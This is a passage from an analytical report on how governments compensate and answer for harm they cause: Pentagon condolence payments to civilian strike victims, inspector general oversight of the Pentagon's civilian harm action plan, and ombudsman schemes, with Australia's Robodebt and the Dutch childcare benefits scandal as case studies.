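The Pentagon posted its first report on the payments in May 2020. It listed 611 payments for 2019, totalling $1,644,116. Defense One's *Why Isn’t the US Compensating Families Torn Apart By Its Air Strikes?* breaks them down by purpose. Only 71 were for deaths or injuries caused by American forces, 65 of them in Afghanistan and six in Iraq. Another 336 were for damaged property. The remaining 204 were "hero payments", mostly to relatives of Afghans whom the enemy had killed while they were helping American or allied forces.

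Section 1213 does not allow payment for harm caused by an enemy, so the hero payments could not have continued under it. The appropriate comparison for the later counts is therefore 71, or 407 if property is included. Gluck also gives a lower 2019 total of $1,544,125 for the same 611 payments. Nobody has explained the difference of almost exactly $100,000.

| Year | Payments reported | What else the Pentagon disclosed |
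|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 611, of which 71 for deaths or injuries | $1,644,116 in total |
| 2020 | None | |
| 2021 | 1 | |
| 2022 | None | |
| 2023 | 2 | No amounts |
| 2024 | No count given | Payment "under consideration" for two incidents; the families from an earlier strike in Iraq wanted no further contact |
| 2025 | No count given | Payment "not appropriate" for any of the three strikes in Yemen |

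The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from CIVIC (2024), and those for later years from the annual reports of the Pentagon, now the Department of War. The end of the war in Afghanistan explains only some of the drop, because the Pentagon reported no payments for 2020, when American troops were still there all year.

The mean payment in 2019 was about $2,691, but this shows little about what the military offered for a death, because most payments were not for deaths. The 71 condolence payments ranged from $169 to $35,000. Many people received none: the Pentagon accepted that it had killed 108 Afghan civilians and injured others that year, but it made only 65 condolence payments in Afghanistan. A single payment may have covered several relatives, however.

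The Pentagon had enough money in 2025 to make a payment for every civilian it counted as killed or injured in Yemen. It counted 396, and the $3 million available for the year would have come to about $7,576 for each. Paying the $5,000 that lower-ranking commanders can approve would have cost $1.98 million, while paying $15,000 each would have cost $5.94 million and exceeded the limit. In its report, the department used the same sentence three times to say it had determined a payment "to not be appropriate", and gave no reason. The law requires it to give its reasons to the congressional committees but not to publish them.

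The Pentagon's payments were not the only American help for civilian victims. In fiscal 2019 Congress gave the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $10 million for Afghan victims of the war and $7.5 million for Iraqi ones. Gluck notes that USAID did not have to serve military aims when it chose whom to help. The Afghan programme provided food, household goods, medical rehabilitation and professional help. Because it also served people harmed by insurgents, helping victims did not amount to an acknowledgement by the force that had harmed them. The US government closed USAID in 2025.

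### The family of Giovanni Lo Porto

The United States has shown that it can pay much more. In January 2015, CIA drones struck an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan and killed two aid workers held hostage there, Giovanni Lo Porto, a 37-year-old Italian, and Warren Weinstein, an American. President Obama acknowledged the strike three months later and promised compensation.

For more than a year after the strike, the family heard nothing from the US government, either directly or through Italian officials. Talks began only after they complained in public in March 2016, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Finally Pays Family of Italian Aid Worker* (2016). The Intercept's *Family of Italian Killed in Drone Strike Gets More Than $1 Million* (2016), drawing on Italian government documents, reports that Lo Porto's parents accepted 1.185 million euros that summer, about $1.3 million, which the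 agreement described as a "donation in the memory" of their son. The United States made the payment ex gratia, admitting no wrongdoing, and the family remained free to take legal action.

| Victims | Payment |
|---|---|
| Giovanni Lo Porto, Pakistan, 2015 | About $1.3 million |
| Four relatives of Basim Razzo, Iraq | $15,000 offered for all four |
| Villagers in the Uruzgan convoy, Afghanistan, 2010 | About $5,000 for each death |
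| 153 people in Yemen, 2025 | Nothing |

Lo Porto's parents received about 260 times what the military paid for each death in Uruzgan, and more than eleven times what it paid for all 23 deaths combined. The nearest comparison in Yemen is the roughly $55,000 that the Yemeni government arranged for the families after the Khashamir strike.

Differences in living costs do not seem to justify the gap. The regulations tell commanders to consider "local economic realities", but the Pentagon wrote them four years later and they do not bind the CIA. By Gluck's figures, the minimum wage in Afghanistan was about $83 a month in 2018, so $5,000 was roughly five years' pay. For Lo Porto's payment to equal five years' pay, he would have had to earn $260,000 a year, which is not plausible for an aid worker. Basing payments on income is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position that they are not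 compensation, since a dead man's earnings matter only when calculating a loss.

A likelier explanation is that the family had the support of a friendly government, a presidential promise and journalists willing to attend a press conference in Rome. Jennifer Gibson of Reprieve, a British legal charity, asked at the time why the government would not apologise to all the civilians it had wrongly killed, "including non-Westerners" (Common Dreams, 2016). Her question still applies. The case at least shows that neither the secrecy of a CIA programme nor the fear of setting a precedent prevents the United States from paying when it wants to.

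### The reasons for not paying

The most common reason is that officers cannot easily check a loss, or hand over money, in a country where they have no troops. Luke Hartig, a former senior counter-terrorism official in the Obama White House, told Emmons that troops on the ground made payment easier, but that he did not "totally buy" this as a reason for paying nobody elsewhere. The regulations make the problem worse by requiring Pentagon personnel to make the payment, so an aid group cannot deliver it. But they allow electronic transfers, and nothing prevents an aid group from putting officers in touch with a family. The American-led coalition reached the families through an NGO after a strike near al Hillah, Iraq, killed two men and injured a third in December 2023.

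In 2022 the Zomia Center, an organisation that helps civilians seek redress, sent US Central Command requests on behalf of eight families in Mosul. They concerned two 2016 strikes in which the military had confirmed civilian harm that same year. One request was for Hassan Aleiwi Muhammad Sultan, who was ten when a strike left him paralysed on his left side. Another was for Iliyas Ali Abd Ali, who had been running a fruit stand and lost a leg. Lack of access does not explain the delay that followed, because the command had the names and the advocates' address. In April 2024 the requests were still pending, according to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024), and the command said it was considering them. The two organisations behind the article, CIVIC and the Zomia Center, hoped for an answer once the command's civilian harm team was fully staffed,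 but that team later shrank to one person.

Enemy control is a better reason not to pay, at least in Yemen. The Houthis hold Sanaa and Saada, and the United States has an obvious interest in not financing them. The rule is still harsh, because it penalises people for living under an armed group that they may never have wanted and may have suffered under. It also doesn't justify refusing to pay the families of the many Ethiopian migrants killed at Saada. Those relatives presumably live mostly in Ethiopia, so although identifying them would take work, the money would not have to pass through Yemen. The reason doesn't apply to Mosul or Raqqa either, because the Islamic State lost both cities in 2017. Amnesty International interviewed more than 100 witnesses and survivors of the battle for Raqqa, and Defense One reported that the US government had contacted none of them.

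Military usefulness best fits the record. According to the regulations, the main goal of the payments is to win and keep the support of local people where American forces operate, and payments may be rare in conventional combat and more frequent in counter-insurgency, where troops meet the population every day. This matches the 2019 figures. The military paid in Afghanistan, where it needed villagers' support, but paid nobody in Syria, although it accepted having killed 21 civilians there that year.

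This policy is at least coherent, and a commander may fairly think that a budget for military operations should serve those operations. But the aim comes from the Pentagon, not Congress. Section 1213 lists local culture and economic conditions as factors in setting the amounts, but does not mention winning support. Hartig had hoped that the regulations would recognise a moral duty to make amends for American mistakes. Under the current regulations, civilians bombed from a great distance are the least likely to be paid, because American soldiers will never have to enter their villages. Software that helps an air force find targets in places where it has no troops would increase the number of such civilians.

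### Help or insult

Some recipients have found the money offensive. Basim Razzo called the $15,000 for his four relatives "an insult to me". After the United States bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, officers at a nearby base gave relatives of the dead thousands of dollars. A nurse in the city described his own payment as "ridiculous and insulting". The families near al Hillah told the coalition, before hearing a figure, that they wanted no further contact. Under the regulations, commanders must consider whether an offer would antagonise the person receiving it. If money would offend, a commander may instead give an object worth no more than $415.

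The Mosul families, however, applied even though they knew that the United States had historically offered a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Their advocates write in Just Security that a small payment would still mean something to some of them, while others mainly wanted an explanation or an apology. Because these families chose to apply, they don't represent people who would refuse a payment, but it is hard to argue that a payment would insult someone who has asked for it. The average payment in Afghanistan in 2019 was about two and a half years' pay at the local minimum wage, a significant sum for a family that has lost its earner.

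Payments may offend partly because families don't know what to expect. A family that has spent months proving a death, and then receives a payment without being told the amount beforehand, has reason to feel humiliated. *DOD's New Ex Gratia Policy* welcomes the published limits for this reason, but notes that a country as rich as the United States could afford to pay survivors more than the munition cost.

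The disclaimer that accompanies these payments may do more harm than the amount paid. In the customs that the military invoked in Iraq, the party at fault pays, and paying settles the matter because it is an admission of fault. Somalis who asked for *diya* were asking for the same thing. An American officer who follows the regulations explains that the money expresses sympathy and is neither compensation nor reparation, which removes most of what made the payment acceptable. A public acknowledgement of responsibility, which the regulations list as another possible response, would cost nothing and might make the payment more acceptable.

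A larger sum does not seem to solve this either. In October 2016, after accepting more than a million euros, Lo Porto's relatives met two American officials, who told them that everyone had followed procedure and that nobody guiding the strike had known about the hostages. This was thought to be the first such meeting of the drone war. *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2016) reports that the family, who had been demanding more information for 18 months, left unsatisfied.

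## Inspectors general

A family can ask the Pentagon for a payment but cannot make it explain why it was still using payment rules it had promised to replace, or why its database of civilian harm never opened. In the United States, getting those explanations is mainly the job of an inspector general, the department's own auditor. Inspectors general usually study how the department operates and rarely examine what happened to one household.

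### What the office can and cannot do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 created the office in a dozen federal agencies, and Congress extended it to the Pentagon in 1982. The president nominates these inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation, and must choose them "without regard to political affiliation", on the basis of integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigation. No member of the armed forces may hold the Pentagon post. The president can remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice, which since 2022 has had to include detailed reasons.

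The Act entitles the inspector general to the department's records and lets him subpoena documents from companies, such as a contractor's test results for a targeting program it built. He reports to Congress twice a year through the secretary, who may add comments but not change the text. Platte Moring, who holds the Pentagon post, described the office in one answer in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Platte B. Moring III* as both an independent entity and the secretary's principal adviser on fraud, waste and abuse.

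In most agencies the head may not stop an inspector general's inquiry. The Secretary of Defense may stop one that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he judges that national security requires it, but he must then give Congress his reasons. AI-supported targeting depends on both kinds of material, so a secretary could use this power to block an inquiry into it.

An inspector general also cannot order anyone to comply. If officials reject a recommendation, he records it as unresolved and keeps asking. The Act bars the secretary from giving him programmes to run, which would rule out putting him in charge of condolence payments. A bereaved relative can write to his hotline, but he does not have to investigate the strike.

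### The inspectors inside the services

The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each have an inspector general, a serving officer whom the service's secretary appoints and can reassign without notifying Congress. The general who reviewed the Kabul strike was one of these inspectors general. They have rank, clearance and technical knowledge, but they don't have the protections of the 1978 Act.

In May 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that US Central Command had followed the rules for choosing and striking targets, and found fault mainly with its paperwork on civilian casualties. Seven months later The New York Times published evidence that the same command had repeatedly misidentified its targets. As at El Burr, staff can follow the procedure and still kill the wrong people, and an audit limited to compliance will not find those cases.

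### The 2022 action plan

The Secretary of Defense ordered the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in January 2022, after press reports on botched strikes, and published it that August. It contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished in four yearly phases by 30 September 2025. The plan drew on nine earlier studies, and in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that it covered 61 of their 68 recommendations. The office also advised the Pentagon to set goals for measuring whether the plan worked, but the Pentagon refused.

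By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article by a CIVIC staff member. Some of them mapped where civilians lived and what they depended on. Others acted as "red teams" to challenge the assumption that a target was what it seemed. Their work might have helped prevent the mistakes made in Uruzgan and Kabul.

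### How the evaluators worked

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published its evaluation of the plan on 13 May 2026. The office had started the evaluation on its own initiative in October 2024, before the change of administration, and finished in September 2025. The evaluators asked every responsible part of the department for progress reports and supporting documents. They visited the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the plan's hub for training and research, and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine outside groups, including CIVIC and Airwars. They did not set out to re-examine individual strikes.

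They rated each part's progress on each action, then combined the ratings.

| Objective | Actions | Rating, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steering committee | 4 | Partially complete |
| 2. Center of Excellence | 11 | Mostly complete |
| 3. Doctrine, training and exercises | 17 | Partially complete |
| 4. Knowledge of civilians in targeting | 14 | Mostly complete |
| 5. Misidentification and bias | 11 | Partially complete |
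| 6. Reporting and database | 14 | Mostly complete |
| 7. Assessments and investigations | 15 | Mostly complete |
| 8. Guidance on responding to harm | 9 | Partially complete |
| 9. Work with foreign partners | 12 | Mostly complete |
| 10. Multinational operations | 14 | Partially complete |
| 11. Dedicated staff | 12 | Mostly complete |

The table follows the evaluation's appendix, which lists six objectives as mostly complete and five as partially complete. The main text lists seven and four, without explaining the difference.

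An objective can count as "mostly complete" when only about a third of the work is under way and none of it is finished. For example, if ten commands must each carry out 14 actions, the objective qualifies once six commands are on track with eight of the actions, even if nobody does anything else. That is 48 of 140 assignments. "Complete" is a very strict label, since one slow command is enough to prevent it. The headline finding, that the Pentagon had not fully implemented a single objective by the deadline, would therefore be true whether the plan narrowly missed or largely failed.

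The evaluators' account suggests a collapse after February 2025. In July 2025 they rated all 11 objectives as at risk because units had stopped work.

### What went wrong, before and after February 2025

Some of the trouble came earlier, because the department hired civilians slowly and some actions had to wait for others. The steering committee, chaired by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024. Even then, some actions were assigned only to "combatant commands". By February 2025, five of ten commands had drafted their own policies on civilian harm, and Central Command's was still in review.

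According to the evaluation's appendix, people who tested the database found it unusable, with significant problems in its data management and interfaces. The Army might have fixed these problems before the planned opening date, but it stopped paying for the work. The Center needed the database for three of the nine purposes that federal law gives it.

In February 2025 the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office and the leadership of the Army each proposed closing the Center or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the 2023 instruction on assessing harm. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals, but units acted as if he had. The steering committee had last met in December 2024, staff left or moved to other jobs, and one command had largely given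 up its civilian harm functions by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change.

The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two members of the military, according to The Intercept, which cited the Center's annual report. Just Security reports seven remaining staff, perhaps counting only the civilians. Officials told The Intercept that those who remained could not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Iran. The Department of War (2026) has since posted the annual report, which states that the department continued to operate the Center throughout fiscal 2025, an accurate description that leaves out most of what happened.

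One federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to comply with it. Another requires it to run the Center and lists the Center's duties. The evaluators warned that without the staff and tools, the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own instruction. Officers at the Joint Staff and the commands added that misidentified targets waste munitions and that the cuts make such errors more likely.

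Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, went further that week, telling the Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, that he was breaking the law. Army Times reported that Driscoll blamed some of the disruption on reorganisation and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. The inspector general's more cautious wording seems right, because he had shown that the department lacked the means to follow the instruction but had not tested whether it broke the instruction in a particular case.

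### What an audit could find out about software

An inspector general is in some ways better placed to examine a faulty targeting program than anyone investigating a single strike, because the program's faults show up as a pattern across many cases. An inspector general could count how many of the targets a program proposed over a year were civilians. One family cannot do that, and a commander's investigating officer would have little reason to try.

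To calculate an error rate, the inspector general would need to know how the strikes turned out, which the database was meant to record in a standard form. If many strikes have no assessment, or have one that relies on the program's own label, the rate he calculates will be too low.

He would also need a standard to judge the program by. Under the action plan, the Joint Staff was to standardise the terms that express certainty in intelligence and operations. The evaluators found that it had only put the terms into doctrine, which is advice, and had not set how certain an officer must be before he treats a target as identified. The Joint Staff replied that the action had never required this. Either way, if a program rates a house 80 per cent likely to be a command post, the officer has no rule for deciding whether that is high enough.

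The Center's own staff have built a prototype AI assistant that helps military planners analyse data about civilians in an area. In an Army exercise it cut the time needed to produce assessments by 97 per cent, according to The Intercept. A defence official told the site that a related tool, which draws on the Maven targeting platform, gave civilians a better layer of protection. That may be true, particularly if the alternative is no assessment, but the 97 per cent figure measures only speed. An assessment based on an outdated record of a building will be wrong however quickly it is produced, and fewer people are now available to notice the error.

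### The Pentagon's answer

The evaluators recommended that the Joint Staff work with the Center on sample guidance and training for the commands, covering matters such as how to identify a target and counter bias. They also recommended that the policy office produce a plan to comply with the two laws, setting out the staff, tools and risks.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied in December 2025 that he partially agreed. He argued that the department already complied with the first law because it had appointed the required senior official, and with the second because the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan. But he thought the Center and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction", and promised to review the Center by the end of January 2026 and the policy by the end of the year. The evaluators answered that the first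 law also requires the appointed official to oversee compliance, and that the second assigns the Center specific tasks. On Colby's reading, the Pentagon could comply by appointing one official and keeping some full-time staff, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that lists nine purposes.

The Joint Staff also partially agreed, but objected to the word "expedite", saying that hurrying its lessons-learned process might lower the quality. It asked the evaluators to delete several criticisms of the steering committee, which it said met regularly and tracked progress. The evaluators declined because the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. They listed both recommendations as unresolved in the final report and asked for fuller answers by 12 June.

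The evaluators could not check the committee's work themselves because policy officials refused to let them observe a meeting, did not supply the committee's governing documents and denied them access to the tool that tracked progress. These were management papers, not secret operational plans. The Act gives an inspector general a right to records, but in practice he has to complain to the secretary or to Congress if officials ignore that right.

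In July 2026 ten Democrats in Congress complained in a letter to Hegseth (Crow and Warren, 2026). They asked why officials had withheld the material and pointed out that he and Colby had promised before their confirmation to cooperate with the inspector general. They blamed the current leadership, but the evaluators did not date the refusals. The committee held no meetings after December 2024, so officials of the previous administration may have turned the observers away.

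### The dismissals and the new inspector general

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, held that the dismissals violated the Inspector General Act. She did not reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The Act can therefore delay a removal and require the president to explain it, but it cannot prevent it.

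Trump had dismissed or demoted about two dozen inspectors general by that autumn, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He had also withheld money from the council that coordinates them, and several of their websites went offline. The Pentagon had gone without a confirmed inspector general before. *Pentagon Getting First Senate-Confirmed Watchdog in 7 Years* (2022) recounts that one acting inspector general was also inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, and that campaigners complained the Pentagon had a part-time watchdog.

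Moring took over on 22 December 2025. The Senate had confirmed him and several others in a single 53–43 party-line vote. He had been a deputy general counsel at the Pentagon during Trump's first term, and most of the inspectors general in that group had also worked for Trump, according to Government Executive's *Most newly confirmed Trump inspectors general previously worked in his administration* (2026). An expert told the magazine that such officials might have to step aside from inquiries into programmes they had worked on.

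Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, called the evaluation a "whitewash" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). He accused the inspector general of ignoring the leadership's wish to shut the whole programme down at once. He also said that 90 per cent of the programme's posts had gone and that what remained of the Center was "a shell on paper".

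Bryant knows the Center well but has a grievance, because the Pentagon forced him out after he protested against the cuts. His figure is about right. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, put the programme at just under 200 people before the cuts and around two dozen, some part-time, by the start of the war with Iran, a loss of nearly nine in ten. The evaluators wrote only that "large numbers" had left the Center, and gave slow hiring and poor committee work more space than the decision to stop.

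The charge still goes too far. The evaluators reported the proposals to abolish the Center, the end of funding and the attempt to repeal the law, and they rejected the department's reading of two statutes. There is also little sign that the new inspector general softened the text. The draft went to the department on 30 September 2025, almost three months before Moring arrived. Colby and the Joint Staff quoted parts of it in their replies, and those passages, including the warning about federal law and the description of units as inactive, are almost unchanged in the version he published. This is weaker evidence about future inquiries, because Moring inherited this one, and an inspector general who wanted to spare the department could quietly choose not to open others.

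### Since the report

The department may soon reverse some of the cuts. Defense One reports that in early 2025 Hegseth polled the top commanders on three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the first, and two rejected all three because they wanted to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and asked to keep all 16 of its staff (other accounts put the team at ten), but it was left with one.

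In April 2026 Colby proposed to Hegseth a programme of 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the old one, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments. The Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. His refusal to draw up a plan was therefore already out of date when it was published. The inspector general may deserve some credit, since Colby had had the draft for six months, but by then commanders were also pressing for a revival and the school strike had angered Congress. In late August the revival was still only a possibility. In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

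Funding may settle the matter before any finding does. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026, according to Just Security, and lawmakers asked in their letter whether the department had spent any of it on civilian protection. The 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated funding. Both chambers' drafts of the 2027 defence bill do include a provision on civilian harm investigations, according to a summary by JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank.

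Government Executive (2026) reported in June that Moring would lead oversight of the war in Iran, with help from the inspectors general of the State Department and USAID. By law, the lead had to be one of those three officials. Moring can examine how Central Command handles reports of civilian deaths, but the families will have to seek compensation elsewhere.

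## Ombudsmen and automated government decisions

An ombudsman usually starts with a complaint from one person who thinks a government office has treated them badly, whereas an inspector general can study a whole department without hearing from anyone it has harmed. Complaining to an ombudsman is free and does not require a lawyer, which matters when a lawyer would cost more than the sum in dispute.

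### From complaint to recommendation

Britain's *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967* sets out a common type of ombudsman system, with some features particular to Britain. People who claim to have suffered injustice because of maladministration complain to a member of Parliament, who passes the complaint to the ombudsman, called the Commissioner in the Act. Maladministration includes long delays, bias and wrong advice. Since January 2025, victims of crime have been able to complain directly to the Commissioner about their treatment as victims. People normally have 12 months to complain. The Commissioner must reject complaints from people who could have gone to a court or tribunal, unless it would be unreasonable to expect them to do so.

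The Commissioner serves a single term of up to seven years, and the monarch can dismiss them for misbehaviour only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. The Commissioner can demand papers from any minister or official and question witnesses on oath. Officials cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy, and the government cannot claim the privilege that would protect its documents in court, so the Commissioner could read the kind of accident report that the widows in *Reynolds* never got. Cabinet papers are exempt. A minister can also forbid the Commissioner to pass on anything that would endanger the state, so the Commissioner may know why something happened but be unable to tell the complainant.

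Remedies are the weak point, because the Commissioner can report that maladministration caused an injustice and recommend an apology or compensation, but cannot order either. In the meantime, a department may continue the action complained of, such as collecting a disputed debt. If it refuses to put things right, the Commissioner can lay a special report before Parliament in the hope that MPs will embarrass the minister.

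### Foreign civilians and soldiers

The British Act covers the Ministry of Defence, but a foreign villager injured by a British missile could not use it. The complainant must live in the United Kingdom, have been there when the government acted, or complain about rights that arose there. The Act also excludes most of what British officials do abroad, anything done to protect the security of the state, and any matter that a minister certifies as affecting relations with another government. The exclusion for acts abroad might not cover a drone crew in England, because it depends on where the official acted, but the villager would still fail the residence test. The Commissioner may also examine only "administrative functions", and launching a missile is hardly one.

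Ombudsmen for the armed forces do not fill this gap, because they mostly handle complaints from soldiers. Under the part of Britain's Armed Forces Act headed *Redress of service complaints*, only people who are or have been subject to service law can complain, and only about their own service. This covers a sergeant's complaint about being unfairly refused promotion, but not a civilian's complaint about a strike the sergeant took part in. In April 2026 an Armed Forces Commissioner took over supervision of this system from the Service Complaints Ombudsman, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Service Complaints process* (2026).

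Australia's *Ombudsman Act 1976* provides for seven ombudsmen, including one for overseas students and one for customers of private health insurers. Its Defence Force Ombudsman deals mainly with serving and former members of the forces. None of the seven is dedicated to people whom Australian forces harm abroad.

The ombudsman model is best judged by how it handles harm that governments do to their own residents, as in two civilian schemes, one Australian and one Dutch.

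### How Robodebt produced false debts

Centrelink, the Australian agency that pays welfare benefits, had long compared the earnings people reported to it with the income their employers reported to the tax office. The comparison found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An online system introduced in July 2016, soon known as Robodebt, was meant to check them all. The department that ran Centrelink expected 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before.

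It made this affordable by shifting work to the people under suspicion. Staff had been able to use legal powers to get pay records from employers, but under the new system the department stopped doing so. People had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If someone did not reply or left gaps, the software filled in the missing pay by spreading the tax office's income figure evenly over the period of employment.

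In an invented case with simplified rules, a student earns $1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $13,000 over the whole year, and the software averages this to $500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in total. The system could add a 10 per cent recovery fee, bringing the bill to about $2,500, although she owes nothing.

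Robodebt applied a fixed rule rather than one learned from data, and anyone who read the rule could see that average income does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The difficulty was getting someone with authority to say that this made the debts unlawful.

### The Ombudsman's reports of 2017 and 2019

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, 87 per cent more than in July 2016. The acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, opened an investigation on his own initiative and published the result in April 2017. In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) found that the first letters had omitted the telephone number of the team that could help, many people did not realise that the system would average their income, and staff often could not explain the debts. His eight recommendations included clearer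 letters, more help for vulnerable people and a full evaluation before the scheme expanded.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" when the department made each decision. He also rejected the claim of a 20 per cent error rate, because that figure was the share of people who turned out to owe nothing after the department contacted them, and the old manual checks had produced a similar share.

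Neither point is very convincing. The information was incomplete because the department had stopped asking employers for it. As for the 20 per cent, the manual checks had concentrated on the riskiest cases, so a system that checked every mismatch should have found a larger share of innocent people. People who never received the letter would also get an averaged debt, so they could not count among those cleared.

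Glenn's report did not address whether averaging was lawful. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) published a follow-up on whether the department had carried out the eight recommendations, and found "significant progress". The letters had improved, but the scheme was still raising debts by averaging.

### The Royal Commission's verdict

In August 2022, after a change of government, Australia set up a royal commission into the Robodebt scheme that could compel evidence in public. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and found in her July 2023 report that the two departments responsible had set out to deceive the Ombudsman. They gave incomplete answers to his requests and held back key documents about the scheme's legality. One former official, Jason McNamara, agreed at a hearing that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman's report, and InDaily's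 *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) says senior staff "effectively co-wrote" it. The minister used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concluded that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer her for prosecution, because her admissions to the inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

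Deception explains only part of the failure. Glenn told the royal commission that he had doubted the scheme's lawfulness at the time and should have referred the department to a tribunal. His draft raised the question, but the final version left it out, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). His office relied on polite requests when it could have issued formal notices backed by penalties. Holmes concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism.

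This failure was especially harmful because an ombudsman can act without waiting for a dispute. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) points out that a court cannot rule on a scheme until someone brings a case, and that hundreds of thousands of people received debt notices before a suitable case arrived. Holmes's preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), names three checks besides the Ombudsman that did nothing to hinder the scheme, including the tribunal that heard welfare appeals.

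Parliament has since strengthened the office. Since 15 February 2025, officials have had a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and investigators can search a department's computer systems themselves, including remotely. The Attorney-General can still block disclosure of specific information on public-interest grounds. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that the changes were piecemeal, because the Ombudsman still cannot decide a complaint and depends on the agency being willing to change its mind. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the bill was a small and sensible part of wider reforms.

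The new powers probably would have uncovered the withheld documents but would not have made a cautious ombudsman publish a doubt he already had. Another proposal by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) may matter more for future software. It suggested that government agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that a public body monitor and audit them. Outside experts could then raise such doubts first.

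### What the lawsuits paid

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. By then, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, it had taken more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, an average of about A$1,900 each.

A class action followed, and the government settled it in 2020. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) values the result at more than $1.8 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, which only returned people to where they should have been. Compensation for having gone without the money came to about $112 million, paid in September 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* says it was calculated much like the interest people could have earned. It did not allow for the distress of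 those who had gone hungry to pay a debt they did not owe, or for the families of people who had killed themselves.

The royal commission's hearings produced evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and in September 2024 the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed. A year later the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. Michelle Rowland, the Attorney-General, announced the payment in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, where she called the scheme "illegal and immoral". Governments are not usually so frank when they pay compensation, and it may have been easier for Rowland because her party's opponents had run the scheme.

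The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), or $3,800 each on average. They could choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their loss. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected.

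### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model trained on past claims to give applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials could see that the model had selected an application, but not why.

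The model's scores influenced whom officials checked, but the worst harm came from how officials and judges interpreted the law. A parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Under a better-designed scheme, a parent who was wrongly flagged would have faced only a few hours of paperwork.

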